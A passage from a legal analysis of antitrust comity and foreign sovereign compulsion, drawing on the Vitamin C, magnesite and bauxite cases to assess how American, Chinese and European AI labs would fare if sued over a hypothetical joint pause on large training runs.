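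Harm to American commerce was the only factor that weighed against dismissal. The jury had put the loss at $54.1 million before trebling. The chamber had aimed for prices high enough to avoid anti-dumping cases but low enough to leave no "profit room for western producers". Its records also contain the assumption that domestic antitrust laws generally do not cover foreign trade. Judge Nardini agreed that the harm was foreseeable, but pointed out that the ministry had set the industry's priorities.

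Reciprocity weighed heavily in favour of dismissal. Nobody had shown that the United States ever orders its exporters to fix prices. If it did, Nardini wrote, it would expect a Chinese court to excuse the exporters and would regard a refusal as an affront.

On foreign relations, Nardini relied on China's repeated protests and thought that collecting the award would cause further irritation. He conceded that judges are ill-equipped to assess relations between states and said he would normally give considerable weight to the State Department's views, but the department had said nothing, which left the court "somewhat in the dark". Because China had objected and the executive branch had offered no contrary view, he concluded that the factor favoured dismissal. The State Department's silence and the fact that the Justice Department had not prosecuted the exporters also helped persuade him that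 the American interest in a private judgment was "substantially diminished".

This is the weakest part of the opinion. Nardini acknowledged in a footnote that the State Department generally stays out of private lawsuits unless the law requires it to take part, so its silence indicates very little. According to Animal Science Products, the Second Circuit never asked for the executive's views after the case came back. Prosecutors may leave a cartel alone for many reasons, including the difficulty of bringing foreign managers to trial.

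The executive had not been entirely silent either. Before the 2018 ruling, the Department of Justice filed its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which criticised the Second Circuit's first decision for giving "too much weight to China's objections to this suit" and too little to the American victims. Nardini set this aside because the brief mainly concerned deference to foreign governments, and because the State Department's legal adviser speaks for the executive on foreign relations. But the brief was filed on behalf of the United States, as its cover states. A court that draws conclusions from the executive's silence should give at least as much weight to its statements.

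### Judge Wesley's dissent

Judge Richard Wesley would have upheld the award. He thought the exporters had two ways to comply with both countries' laws.

The companies could have left the subcommittee. Its 2002 charter described it as a voluntary body and let members withdraw, and Chinese rules told the chamber to treat non-members' contracts the same as members'. A company outside the subcommittee could have set its own price, at or above the minimum, and still received the stamp. Wesley compared this to a Supreme Court case about rent control in Berkeley, California, where landlords who all obeyed the same price ceiling did not conspire, because Section 1 requires an agreement. He also pointed out that the majority read Chinese law as requiring even companies outside the subcommittee to coordinate, which the ministry had never argued.

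The manufacturers could also have stayed in the subcommittee without agreeing on any price above the minimum. Wang Qi, an executive of a manufacturer that had settled, testified that the chamber did not mind what his company charged above the minimum price of $3.35. "Yes, when it's over they don't care," he said. Nardini answered that Wang had also described talking to competitors about raising prices, and that the duty was to coordinate, so nobody needed to order a particular price. Nardini was assuming that this duty extended above the minimum, which was the point in dispute.

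Wesley gave the ministry's statements no deference because the ministry had mixed up the old and new rules and had not addressed the right to resign or a provision that let customs and the chambers suspend price review. China also first took this position during litigation, and it contradicted what China had told the WTO. He did not see why a government's first appearance in an American court should make a self-serving account more credible.

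Wesley thought comity should reconcile the main concerns of both legal systems. China said it wanted to avoid anti-dumping penalties, and the minimum price dealt with that. Excusing agreements on much higher prices gave China more than its policy required. Wesley also noted that the leading cases refer to the "degree" of conflict, which suggests that a court can find a conflict over part of what companies did. If Chinese law did require a minimum price, he would have sent the case back so the trial court could award damages only for prices above it. The buyers' expert had already calculated damages assuming a rigid floor of $3.35.

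Wesley has the better argument about prices. The documents support a duty to agree on a minimum price, but nobody produced a rule requiring that it be $9.20. His argument about leaving the subcommittee is less certain, because four manufacturers dominated the industry and the 2002 notice was written on the assumption that somebody would negotiate a price. If all four had resigned, there would have been no negotiated price to enforce.

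The Second Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2021. The buyers asked the Supreme Court for review in March 2022, and Dodge, his colleague Paul Stephan and the US Chamber of Commerce filed supporting briefs (Supreme Court docket *No. 21-1283*, 2022). The Court denied the request on 3 October 2022 without giving reasons. The denial does not endorse the Second Circuit's 2021 decision, but that decision still binds federal trial courts in New York.

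### Should judges be weighing foreign policy?

Dodge argues that the balancing is largely a formality, because most of the factors must favour dismissal whenever a foreign state orders its companies to fix prices. The companies will be foreign and will have acted abroad. Reciprocity will favour dismissal because the United States would always want its own orders respected, and the effect on foreign relations will favour it as soon as the foreign government complains. The only factor on the other side is the harm to Americans, which did not prevail even at $54 million. He also notes that in *Kirkpatrick*, the case about Nigerian bribes, the Supreme Court refused to let the risk of embarrassing a foreign government decide an act of state case. Under comity, however, a similar risk can count towards dismissal.

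Nardini's defence was that hearing a case also has consequences for foreign policy. The Supreme Court has warned judges against reading American law to have effects abroad that the political branches did not clearly intend. After a dismissal, the US government can still negotiate or bring a trade case, whereas a judge cannot easily undo the diplomatic effects of a judgment. This is a respectable argument for caution, but it better supports asking the State Department for its opinion than guessing at it. It also does not apply when the government brings the case, because prosecutors can consult the State Department before they file.

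A second objection is that Congress wrote no balancing test into the Sherman Act or the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982. In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court used comity to interpret the 1982 act for all cases at once. It rejected case-by-case comity analysis as "too complex to prove workable", citing *Mannington Mills* as an example. It later refused to balance interests case by case under the securities laws in 2010 and the racketeering laws in 2016. Animal Science Products concluded that the Court had already settled how comity limits the Sherman Act, and that judges may not reopen the question for each defendant.

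Nardini relied on *Empagran* too. He read it as confirming that courts should interpret antitrust statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other states, a rule of interpretation that goes back to Chief Justice John Marshall in 1804. He could also say that *Hartford Fire* had left open what happens in a true conflict, and that *Empagran* did not involve one. The precedents do leave that gap, but it is odd to fill it by interpretation if the same words of the Sherman Act then cover a company when the State Department objects to dismissal and not when it stays silent. Scholars are still looking for a compromise, and *Divined Comity*, a Fordham law journal article, proposes what it calls a common-sense approach to future comity defences.

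The third objection is that the doctrine rewards companies for helping to write the rule they rely on. The four original defendants made up the council that ran the subcommittee, and before 2002 its charter let them propose annual quotas and, in urgent cases, coordinate prices. The compulsion defence at least partly guards against this through its conditions on procured orders, severe sanctions and good faith. Comity, as the Second Circuit applies it, has no such conditions. Dodge calls the result a "get out of jail free card", since a foreign government only has to pass a law that appears to require coordination, then file a brief complaining about the lawsuit.

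The Second Circuit reasoned in 2016 that a law binds companies regardless of who lobbied for it. This view is also supported by the fact that a government determined to raise prices can set them itself, leaving American buyers paying just as much with no agreement to sue over. But the government then has to take responsibility for the price and enforce it, and cannot simply approve whatever a cartel has chosen. Dodge would instead deal with cases like Vitamin C under the compulsion defence, and the US government suggested in its brief that this might have been the better approach. That defence would protect companies that face a serious threat but leave those that welcomed the rule liable for their cartel.

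### Where the customers sue

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about comity for decades. The doctrine began in the Ninth and Third Circuits, and the Second Circuit took it up in the 1980s. In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), the D.C. Circuit refused to weigh one state's interests against another's. The American Law Institute dropped its balancing test in 2018, after finding that the practice of states did not support it as a rule of international law.

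Animal Science Products told the Supreme Court that the 2021 decision conflicted with at least five other circuits. In *United States v. Nippon Paper* (1997), a criminal case about price-fixing in Japan, the First Circuit said that the Supreme Court's reading of Section 1 left no ambiguity for comity to resolve. The Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly in *Minn-Chem*, the potash case, and had written in 2010 that the diplomatic consequences of a prosecution were a matter for the political branches. The decisions from the Eighth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits support the company's claim less, because they concerned how closely a plaintiff's injury must follow from an American effect. None of these cases involved a company whose own government had ordered it to break US antitrust law, so the conflict with the Second Circuit is more about method than about results.

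The difference could still affect where the customers in the example pause file their case. Courts in New York and Chicago both apply the looser test of a "direct" effect under the 1982 statute, which makes them attractive to plaintiffs. But New York is the riskiest place to sue a Chinese lab that had orders from Beijing, because of how its courts treat comity. Considering both points, Chicago would probably suit the customers better, if they could establish jurisdiction there.

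### The Chinese labs in versions A and B

In version A, where the Chinese labs have made a private promise without an order from anyone, comity dismissal should fail before the court reaches the other factors. Chinese law would not have required the labs to join the pause, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws by staying out of it. Beijing's public support for the pause would not help them, since Britain's approval did not help the London reinsurers.

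Version B is different if the labs have proved compulsion, meaning that Beijing ordered them to join the pause and would have punished a refusal severely. They could then plead compulsion as a defence, with comity as a fallback because the Supreme Court has never confirmed the compulsion defence. Both arguments depend on what Beijing ordered. If it had ordered the labs only to stay below the limit, each could have complied on its own, like the Berkeley landlords. There would then be no true conflict, because the Sherman Act does not require anyone to train a model.

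If a court judged the pause under the rule of reason, the labs might also have to go through much of a trial before a judge could say that a true conflict existed. The court would not know whether US law forbade the agreement until it had examined the agreement's purpose and effects. The vitamin C exporters did not have this problem, because price-fixing is illegal per se and a requirement to fix prices therefore plainly conflicted with US law.

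If they got that far, the remaining factors would be more evenly balanced than they were in 2021.

| Factor | Vitamin C exporters | Chinese labs in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality and place | Chinese companies agreed with each other in China, which favoured dismissal | The labs stop training in China, but they made their promise to American and European rivals, so this favours dismissal less |
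| Enforcement and other remedies | A Chinese court might refuse to enforce the judgment; no strong effect either way | The same doubt, though a lab with American customers may have money that a US court can reach |
| Harm to American commerce | Foreseeable, and higher profits were an aim; against dismissal | Foreseeable, though the stated aim is safety; against dismissal |
| Reciprocity | Heavily in favour of dismissal | In favour of dismissal |
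| Foreign relations | China protested and the State Department was silent; in favour of dismissal | Depends largely on what Washington tells the court |

Reciprocity should help the Chinese labs more than it helped the exporters. The United States does not order its companies to fix prices, but it might one day order American labs to limit their training, and it would then want Chinese courts to excuse them. An injunction against honouring the pause would also require the Chinese labs to disobey Beijing, which is the situation the seventh *Mannington Mills* factor describes.

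Foreign relations would probably decide whether the court dismissed the claims against Chinese labs. The State Department could ignore a dispute about vitamins, but it would struggle to ignore one about an AI agreement that included Chinese labs. If it told the court that the lawsuit endangered talks with Beijing, a judge in New York would very likely dismiss those claims. If the administration opposed the pause and told the court so, the labs would lose the foreign-relations factor, which Nardini had resolved in China's favour by default. The outcome for the Chinese labs might therefore depend on who was president when the motion to dismiss came up.

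In the 2021 decision, Nardini left out the tenth *Mannington Mills* factor, whether a treaty has addressed the issue, as irrelevant. It would also be irrelevant in versions A and B, since neither includes a treaty. The Third Circuit did not explain which way a treaty should count. Presumably a treaty that called for the pause would favour dismissal, because the United States would have agreed to the conduct in dispute, while one that left antitrust claims untouched might count against dismissal.

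## Would directions from Beijing or Brussels count as compulsion?

A Chinese lab that pleads compulsion in version B of the example pause has to show that Beijing ordered it to join and would have punished a refusal. A European lab has to show the same about Brussels or its own national government. Chinese officials have several ways to stop a training run, some of which leave little written record. The European Commission works under a detailed published statute, but the statute probably doesn't let it stop a company from training a model.

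### How Beijing could stop a training run

The clearest instrument would be a national law, or a regulation from the State Council (China's cabinet), that capped the size of training runs and penalized violations. China had apparently published no such rule by late 2026. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains only general provisions on AI, such as supporting research and strengthening safety supervision. A published cap would do well on nearly all the considerations that the U.S. Supreme Court listed in 2018 for weighing a foreign government's account of its law. A judge could read the text, see who issued it, and check that it predated the lawsuit.

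A ministry or regulator could act faster. The most likely one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and most AI services. But China's Legislation Law forbids ministries to impose new duties on companies without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. The customers in the example pause would argue that the order lacked such a basis and was invalid, but the act of state doctrine should prevent an American court from deciding that question. The labs would find it harder to show that the penalty was serious enough, as the compulsion defence generally requires, because a ministry rule on its own authority can provide for little more than a warning, public criticism or a limited fine. A careful regulator would therefore tie its order to a statute with heavier sanctions.

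China already uses a filing system for AI services. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The CAC can use this process to keep a model off the Chinese market. But the measures exempt research and development that does not serve the public in China, so a lab whose filing failed could still train the model and sell access to it abroad. A failed filing would therefore not explain why a lab did not train a model.

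A licence requirement for the training run itself would be much better evidence of compulsion. China has required such licences for exports. USTR, the US trade negotiating office, told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that China's Ministry of Commerce and customs published a catalogue of restricted goods, including bauxite, which companies could export only with the ministry's approval. If a published rule required a licence for every run above 10^27 floating-point operations, a lab that was refused one could show a court the rule, its licence application and the refusal.

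Beijing can also control computing resources by stopping chips at the border or deciding which data centres receive public money and electricity. Customs records and contracts would document this. A lab without chips cannot train, but the shortage does not oblige it to make any agreement with its rivals. The shortage would therefore help the lab mainly in contesting damages.

Officials can also tell a company what they want in a meeting or by telephone. Shen Sibao claimed in the Vitamin C litigation that such directions are binding. China's Administrative Penalty Law complicates that claim, because it bars officials from basing a penalty on an unpublished rule. The labs would reply that officials can punish a company in other ways, such as delaying its next filing or ending its subsidies.

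### What officials wrote down about Nvidia's chips

For example, in July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publicly announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. But the announcement contained no instruction to Chinese companies to stop buying the chip.

Instructions to the buyers are known mainly from the press. The Financial Times reported in September 2025, citing unnamed people, that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had told technology companies not to buy the more powerful H200 unless it was necessary. Neither report was based on a published order. Even if both were accurate, the exception for necessary purchases would weaken a claim of compulsion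 in court, because a company that decides for itself what is necessary still has a choice.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the Chinese lab DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems. If a lab can set guidance aside when it proves inconvenient, and nobody publicly punishes it, customers will argue that the guidance was only advice. None of these episodes involved a limit on the size of training runs. They show that Chinese regulators steer AI companies informally, but a court would still need evidence that regulators had done so in the case before it.

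### The magnesite exporters

An American judge has accepted that a government can compel companies through unwritten directions. In 2005 two American buyers, Resco and Animal Science Products, which also led the Vitamin C case, sued seventeen Chinese companies for fixing the export price of magnesite, a mineral used in making furnaces and kilns. The companies that asked the court to dismiss the case argued that China had required them to observe a minimum price. They had set this price through a chamber of commerce for metals, minerals and chemicals, which had about 4,000 members. The buyers answered that the companies had helped to choose the price, that none claimed to have been punished for ignoring it, and that the requirement appeared only in scattered notices, circulars and officials' remarks.

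In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. China National Metals & Minerals Import* (2010), the New Jersey district judge Garrett Brown rejected all of these arguments. He reasoned that a rarely enforced rule could still compel, just as the law against shoplifting binds everyone although the police catch few shoplifters. So could an uncodified or loosely worded one. He proposed asking whether a reasonable company in the exporter's position, knowing the local law, economy and politics, would have felt obliged to comply, rather than how a foreigner or an unusually bold company would have reacted. Officials had discretion over the punishment, but he considered the possible loss of an exporter's licence, and therefore its livelihood, severe enough.

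Brown also found that the chamber was part of the Chinese government, partly because it allocated export quotas. Resco had weakened its own position by telling American officials in a separate trade case that the Chinese government ran those quotas. A lab's customers could face the same problem if they had earlier complained to Washington that Beijing controls China's AI companies.

His opinion is the most useful one for a lab that received only a telephone call, but it does not bind any court. He had dismissed the case under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act, and the Third Circuit vacated that dismissal, according to Justia's *Animal Science Prods. Inc. v. China Minmetals Corp* (2011). *Foreign Sovereign Compulsion*, a review of the Chinese export cases by Hockett, Cohen and colleagues, adds that the trial court dismissed the case again in 2014 for lack of antitrust standing,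 and had not ruled on a renewed compulsion defence by early 2016.

Brown was also stricter about minimum prices than his general approach suggests. He would have excused the exporters only for following a minimum that the government had mandated and that both the companies and the enforcing officials knew. If no such figure existed, he would have treated the minimum as zero and any agreed price as a private bargain. He planned to make the exporters produce a verified schedule of the official minimum for every three months of the period.

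A judge could ask the Chinese labs for something similar. If a regulator had only told them to be careful with very large runs, without setting a ceiling, the figure of 10^27 would be the labs' own choice. If Beijing had set the ceiling at 10^27 but the labs had agreed on one half as high, the order would not cover runs between the two limits.

### The bauxite votes

In Pennsylvania, Resco also sued two Chinese exporters of bauxite, another raw material for heat-resistant linings. They belonged to a branch of the same chamber, whose members met every year and voted on the next year's export quota. Judge Joy Flowers Conti (2016), in *RESCO PRODUCTS, INC. v. NANCHUAN MINERALS GROUP CO., LTD. et al*, ruled for the exporters without a trial, even though the votes looked like an agreement to restrict output.

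She relied on what the government did after the votes. Members resolved that the 2008 quota should be one million tons or more, but the ministry's bidding committee released 940,000. The following year they voted to keep 940,000, but the committee released 930,000. Conti concluded that the votes were only opinions the exporters had offered to the ministry. The alleged votes on prices were about the fee for an export licence. In late 2004 members debated a minimum fee of 180 yuan (about $22) a ton, compared with the $154 or more a ton that Resco had been paying for the bauxite itself.

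Conti found no evidence from which a jury could infer an agreement, so she did not have to decide whether Chinese orders would have excused one. Her reasoning was therefore narrower than Hockett and colleagues suggest when they describe the ruling as a victory for the compulsion defence. She also had no statement from the ministry, which never appeared in the case, although an official of the chamber's bidding office explained the votes in a declaration.

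The Chinese labs could not simply copy the bauxite exporters, because in the example pause they made a promise to their rivals. But the case suggests a safer way to arrange a pause. Each lab could advise its regulator separately, and the regulator could set a ceiling that no lab controlled.

### A secret order, a late letter and a denial

Suppose a Chinese lab tells the court that an internal notice from the CAC ordered it to stop training. The judge would want to see the notice, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China unless the authorities approve. If Beijing approved, the lab could produce the notice together with its own records from the time, such as minutes of a meeting or an instruction to its engineers to cancel a run. This would be good evidence even though the order was never published. If Beijing refused and sent a letter instead,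 the judge would probably wonder why it was willing to describe the order but not to show it.

If an official gave the direction by telephone, the lab might also have to prove the call with admissible evidence, perhaps to a jury. The freedom that Rule 44.1 gives judges covers only the meaning of foreign law, and whether an official called a lab on a particular day looks more like an ordinary question of fact. A newspaper article quoting unnamed people would then count for little.

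Which government body writes the letter also matters. Brown was willing to treat the Ministry of Commerce as nearly the final authority on its own directives, but less so on how other bodies operated. Since the 2018 ruling, judges don't have to defer that much, but the distinction still makes sense. A letter from the CAC about its own order should carry more weight than one from the Ministry of Commerce about the same order.

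A court may reject even the right ministry's account, as Judge Brian Cogan (2011) did with the Ministry of Commerce's in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*. The Second Circuit's later method of taking Chinese law at face value was more favorable to the ministry, but it requires a written law or order. A letter written during the lawsuit, with no order attached, would not be enough.

Suppose that, before the lawsuit, a Chinese spokesperson had publicly denied that any limit on training existed. The ministry faced a milder version in the Vitamin C litigation, where the buyers quoted officials saying that Chinese companies set prices according to market demand. It replied that the officials had been describing China's economy in general, in a context unrelated to export rules. A flat denial would be much harder to explain. The government might say that it had kept the limit secret for security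 reasons. That is believable, but the lab would need documents from before the denial to support it.

A statement from the US government might not help the lab either. Hockett and colleagues note that the US Trade Representative had complained to the WTO that China was fixing the prices and volumes of vitamin C exports, which was what the exporters were arguing. This did not persuade Cogan.

The lab must also show that the order was in force during the pause. Cogan noted that China had told the WTO that in May 2008 it stopped imposing penalties under its 1996 rules on low-priced exports, although it did not formally repeal the rules until September 2010. An AI regulator could likewise stop enforcing a ceiling without repealing it.

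### What Brussels can require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its basic duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
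- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that ignores a request from the Commission can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million. An American court would probably regard the request as a command because of this penalty. It should also accept the Commission as a government, although the EU is not a state. In 2014 the Second Circuit treated the European Community, the EU's predecessor, as an agency or instrumentality of foreign states.

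The bigger problem is the limit on what the Commission can order. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. But a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations in training, and providers of the most capable models must deal with risks that arise during development. These provisions might support a measure against further training of a model that is already on the market. The better reading of Article 93, however, is that it does not allow the Commission to forbid an entirely new training run.

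If so, the European lab could not use Article 93 to explain why it had joined the pause. If the Commission warned it that a larger model would never reach European customers, the lab would have less reason to train the model, but it could still do so and sell access in the United States. Its own government might try to impose a national ban, but the Act's preamble states that member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises it. The government would probably have to rely on national security, which is outside the Act.

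Article 93 also lets the Commission open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. Suppose the European lab offered in such a dialogue not to train above 10^27 floating-point operations. The Commission might doubt its power to accept a commitment about training, but if it accepted, the lab would be bound from then on and could show the court the decision.

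But nobody made it offer that figure, and it could have let the Commission impose a measure instead. An American court that followed *Mannington Mills*, under which a company has no defence if it could legally have refused, would probably not treat the offer as compelled. The lab would have a better case for what it did after the decision, since by then it could no longer withdraw the offer. Even so, the decision would bind the lab to the Commission without requiring it to make the same promise to four competitors.

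European customers could also sue under the EU's own competition law, which has a state compulsion defence. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the competition rules do not apply if national legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) dealt with informal pressure in *Asia Motor France* (1996), about limits on imports of Japanese cars into France. It held that if no binding rule required the conduct, a company needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the authorities imposed it through irresistible pressure, such as a threat of measures that would cause the company substantial losses. An unrecorded telephone call would rarely meet that standard. The defence is also less secure when the national law breaches EU law. In a 2003 case about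 a consortium of Italian match producers, the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to set such a law aside. The companies escaped penalties for past conduct that the law had required, but could face them if they continued after the authority's decision became final.

### When the labs ask for the order

The labs in the example pause might agree on a limit and then ask their governments to impose it. Under an earlier line of cases, beginning with *Sisal Sales*, companies cannot use the compulsion defence if they procured the order they rely on.

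Brown gave the best answer on the labs' side. Legislators have to obey the laws they write, and a company that comments on a draft regulation must still comply with the final version. He treated the exporters' part in choosing the minimum price as separate from obeying it afterwards. The labs also have a practical argument, because a regulator can hardly choose a sensible ceiling for training runs without asking the companies that carry them out. If a lab lost its defence by answering, labs that had helped their regulator would be worse off in court than those that had stayed silent, although all would face the same penalty for disobeying.

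The customers would reply that the defence exists for companies caught between two countries' laws, and that a lab that wanted the order was not in that position. Cogan, in a passage that Hockett and colleagues quote, wrote that a government's statement warrants "a more careful scrutiny" when the alleged compulsion serves the companies' own interest, and he thought real compulsion unlikely in such cases. A pause leaves a lab's expensive chips idle and delays its new products, but a Chinese lab that is behind its American rivals gains if they have to stop too. The customers would surely look for internal messages showing that the lab had weighed these effects.

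The order of events may not show whether a government compelled an industry's conduct. Cogan recorded that the vitamin C exporters' subcommittee adopted its charter on 11 October 1997, more than six weeks before the government notice that required the subcommittee to exist. Those dates fit either of two explanations: the industry wrote the rules and had the government endorse them, or officials told the industry in advance what they were about to require. Trager, the first judge in that case, worried about the first possibility.

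The better approach is to ask whether the government made its own decision. A request from the labs should not by itself defeat the defence. A regulator that takes evidence from others, gives its own reasons and chooses a different ceiling from the one the labs proposed has plainly decided something, as the Chinese ministry did with the bauxite quotas. A regulator that issues the labs' agreement unchanged a week later seems only to have endorsed it. Even a real decision does not protect what the labs did before it. If the labs agreed in January and the order came in April, they would have no compulsion defence for the first three months.

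A court would probably rank forms of direction roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest evidence that a government had ordered a lab to join the pause.

| Form of direction | Why it would help the lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published law or regulation that sets a ceiling and a penalty, and requires labs to join the pause | The judge can read it, and it predates the lawsuit | Few, unless the labs wrote it themselves |
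| Published ministry order, or refusal of a licence for a training run | Dated, official and specific | The penalty may be small, and the order may not cover the promise to rivals |
| Unpublished written order, produced in court with the lab's records from the time | Shows what officials demanded and how the lab reacted | Officials may have had no lawful way to punish a refusal |
| Commitment that the European Commission has made binding | A formal decision, with fines for a breach | The lab chose the terms, and the Commission's power over training is doubtful |
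| Telephone call or meeting, confirmed by witnesses or minutes | Brown accepted that unwritten rules can compel | Often sets no definite ceiling |
| Restriction on selling a model in the EU or China | Proves a real command | Does not forbid training |
| Ministry letter written after the lawsuit began, with no order attached | The judge must give it respectful consideration | Its purpose is to help the lab win |
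| The same letter after a public denial that any limit exists | The government may be able to explain the denial | Contradicts the government's earlier position |
| Press reports citing unnamed people | May lead the parties to better evidence | Prove little by themselves |

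## What exposure remains for the American labs?

If a court excuses the Chinese labs in version B of the example pause, or declines to hear the claims against them, the customers can still pursue their claims against the two American labs. Those labs have fewer defences, and they may have to pay for losses on models they never sold.

Foreign orders do little to protect American labs, because the compulsion defence covers only what a government requires within its own territory. No Chinese or European law obliges an American lab to leave its chips idle in Texas. Comity does not help either, since a lab that could lawfully have kept training faces no true conflict between US and foreign law. However, if an American lab trained some of its models in France and the French government prohibited large runs there, the order could excuse the lab for those runs. The customers would then base their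 case on the runs it cancelled in the United States.

The case can also proceed without the foreign labs because the two American labs made a promise to each other, and two companies are enough for an agreement. A Chinese lab's proof of compulsion explains only that lab's conduct. If only one American lab had joined the pause, it could at least argue that everyone else in the agreement was carrying out a state's orders.

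### One company can owe the whole loss

Antitrust conspirators are jointly and severally liable, so a successful plaintiff can collect the entire judgment from any one of them. In many other kinds of American lawsuit, a defendant who pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, a right called contribution. The Supreme Court refused to create that right for antitrust defendants in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981).

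A construction company that had bought concrete from Texas Industries in New Orleans accused it of fixing prices with other manufacturers, but sued only Texas Industries. When Texas Industries learned which competitors the company suspected, it tried to bring them into the case to share any damages. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous Court that neither the antitrust statutes nor judge-made federal law gave Texas Industries a right to make them contribute. He reasoned that treble damages showed Congress wanted to punish and deter violations, and that nothing suggested it also wanted to soften the consequences for violators.

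Supporters of contribution told the Court that without it, a plaintiff can choose which conspirator pays, and a minor participant may pay more than the ringleader. Opponents argued that a company that might have to pay for everyone has more reason to stay out of a conspiracy, and that trials would be longer if the defendants also had to litigate their shares. Burger thought Congress should weigh these effects, and Congress has never created a general right of contribution in antitrust cases.

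Congress has made one exception to joint liability, in a 2004 statute that rewards companies for reporting cartels. A company that obtains leniency from the Justice Department and helps the plaintiffs owes only single damages on its own sales. An American lab could hardly rely on this exception for a pause it had announced publicly, because prosecutors could learn of the pause without the lab's help.

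Companies can also agree in advance how to divide a judgment, usually by market share. The American labs could ask the Chinese labs to sign such a contract, but might have to enforce it in China. The customers would probably cite the contract to the jury as evidence that the labs had expected to be sued.

### A $1 billion overcharge

Suppose the customers prove that the pause made them overpay by $1 billion, with $700 million of that on purchases from the two American labs and $300 million on purchases from the Chinese labs. The European lab sold nothing to these customers. One American lab has settled for $200 million and the court has dismissed all three foreign labs, so only the other American lab is left at the end of the trial.

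| Step | If the Chinese sales count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | $1 billion | $700 million |
| After trebling | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Minus the settlement | $200 million | $200 million |
| The last American lab owes | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

Courts treble the damages before subtracting the settlement, a method the Ninth Circuit adopted in 1957. If they subtracted the settlement first, the last lab would owe $2.4 billion on the higher figure, because each dollar of the settlement would reduce the trebled damages by three dollars. The losing lab must also pay the customers' reasonable legal fees.

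If the two American labs had equal sales, each collected $350 million of the overcharge. The lab that settled pays $200 million, which is less than it gained, while the lab that went to trial pays $2.8 billion, eight times what it gained. This difference puts heavy pressure on a lab to settle even if it has a good defence, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $2.8 billion is an expected loss of $280 million, more than the $200 million settlement.

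### Should the American lab pay for Chinese sales?

The $300 million overcharge on Chinese models adds $900 million to the last lab's bill after trebling. The customers would argue that a conspirator is liable for all the harm the conspiracy caused, whoever made the sale. A Chinese lab's sales would still count if it had gone bankrupt or if the customers had never managed to serve it with the complaint, and they would say the same of a lab dismissed on comity grounds. They would argue that a court dismisses the Chinese labs out of respect for China, without finding that the agreement was lawful or that the customers lost less, so the dismissal need not reduce what an American lab owes.

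The American lab has a better reply if the court dismissed the Chinese labs because the Sherman Act did not cover what they did. The Second Circuit used comity to interpret the statute in this way in the Vitamin C litigation. If the Chinese labs broke no American law, the American lab should not owe damages for the Chinese labs' sales. The argument is stronger still if the Chinese labs proved that their government compelled their conduct. In *Interamerican*, the court treated companies that obeyed a compulsory government order as if the state itself had acted.

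The Chinese labs would then resemble sellers outside a cartel who raise their prices because the cartel has raised its own. Courts disagree about whether those sellers' customers can recover damages from the cartel. The Third Circuit rejected such a claim in *Mid-West Paper v. Continental Group* (1979), partly because it is hard to determine how much of an outsider's price the cartel caused.

The lab could also contest causation. If Beijing would have stopped the Chinese labs anyway, the promise among the five labs did not make Chinese models any weaker. But this argument does not eliminate the whole $300 million, because if the American labs had kept training, competition from their better models might have forced the Chinese labs to charge less for their existing models. If a jury attributed $100 million of the Chinese overcharge to the American labs' pause, the last lab would owe $2.2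 billion.

The same argument could reduce the other $700 million. Some of the overcharge on American models presumably came from the absence of new Chinese ones, and the American lab could argue that Beijing would have caused that part anyway. A foreign order might therefore reduce what the American lab owes even if it does not excuse the lab.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a dismissed foreign company's sales count. The customers' reading seems better if the court dismissed the Chinese labs for lack of personal jurisdiction or declined to hear the claims against them. The American lab's reading seems better if the Chinese labs proved that Beijing compelled their conduct. The American labs therefore have a financial interest in the grounds for dismissal, and might end up supporting Beijing's account of its own orders.

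### Encouragement from Washington

The American labs might argue that their own government wanted the pause. The main precedent against this argument is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), a criminal case about gasoline prices in the Midwest. In the 1930s, small refiners with little storage were selling surplus gasoline cheaply, which lowered the market price. The major oil companies agreed that each would buy the surplus of one or more of these refiners, known as its "dancing partners".

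The companies pointed out that federal officials had wanted to end the price wars and had encouraged the industry to stabilise prices. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let the government exempt industry agreements from antitrust law by formally approving them, but the companies never obtained that approval. They also kept buying after the Supreme Court struck down the main part of the Act in 1935.

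Justice William Douglas wrote that officials might have known of the programme and "winked at" or "tacitly approved" it, but that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it and no other way would do. His reasoning applies with at least as much force when Congress has provided no procedure at all, since an official cannot suspend a statute by approving conduct that it forbids.

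The compulsion defence exists to protect companies caught between two countries' laws, so a telephone call from a Chinese regulator might excuse a Chinese lab, while a public request from the president would not excuse an American one. Although this can look unfair, an American lab breaks no law by turning down a request from the White House. If officials threatened it, its position would be more sympathetic, but it would still need to show that Congress had authorised the threat.

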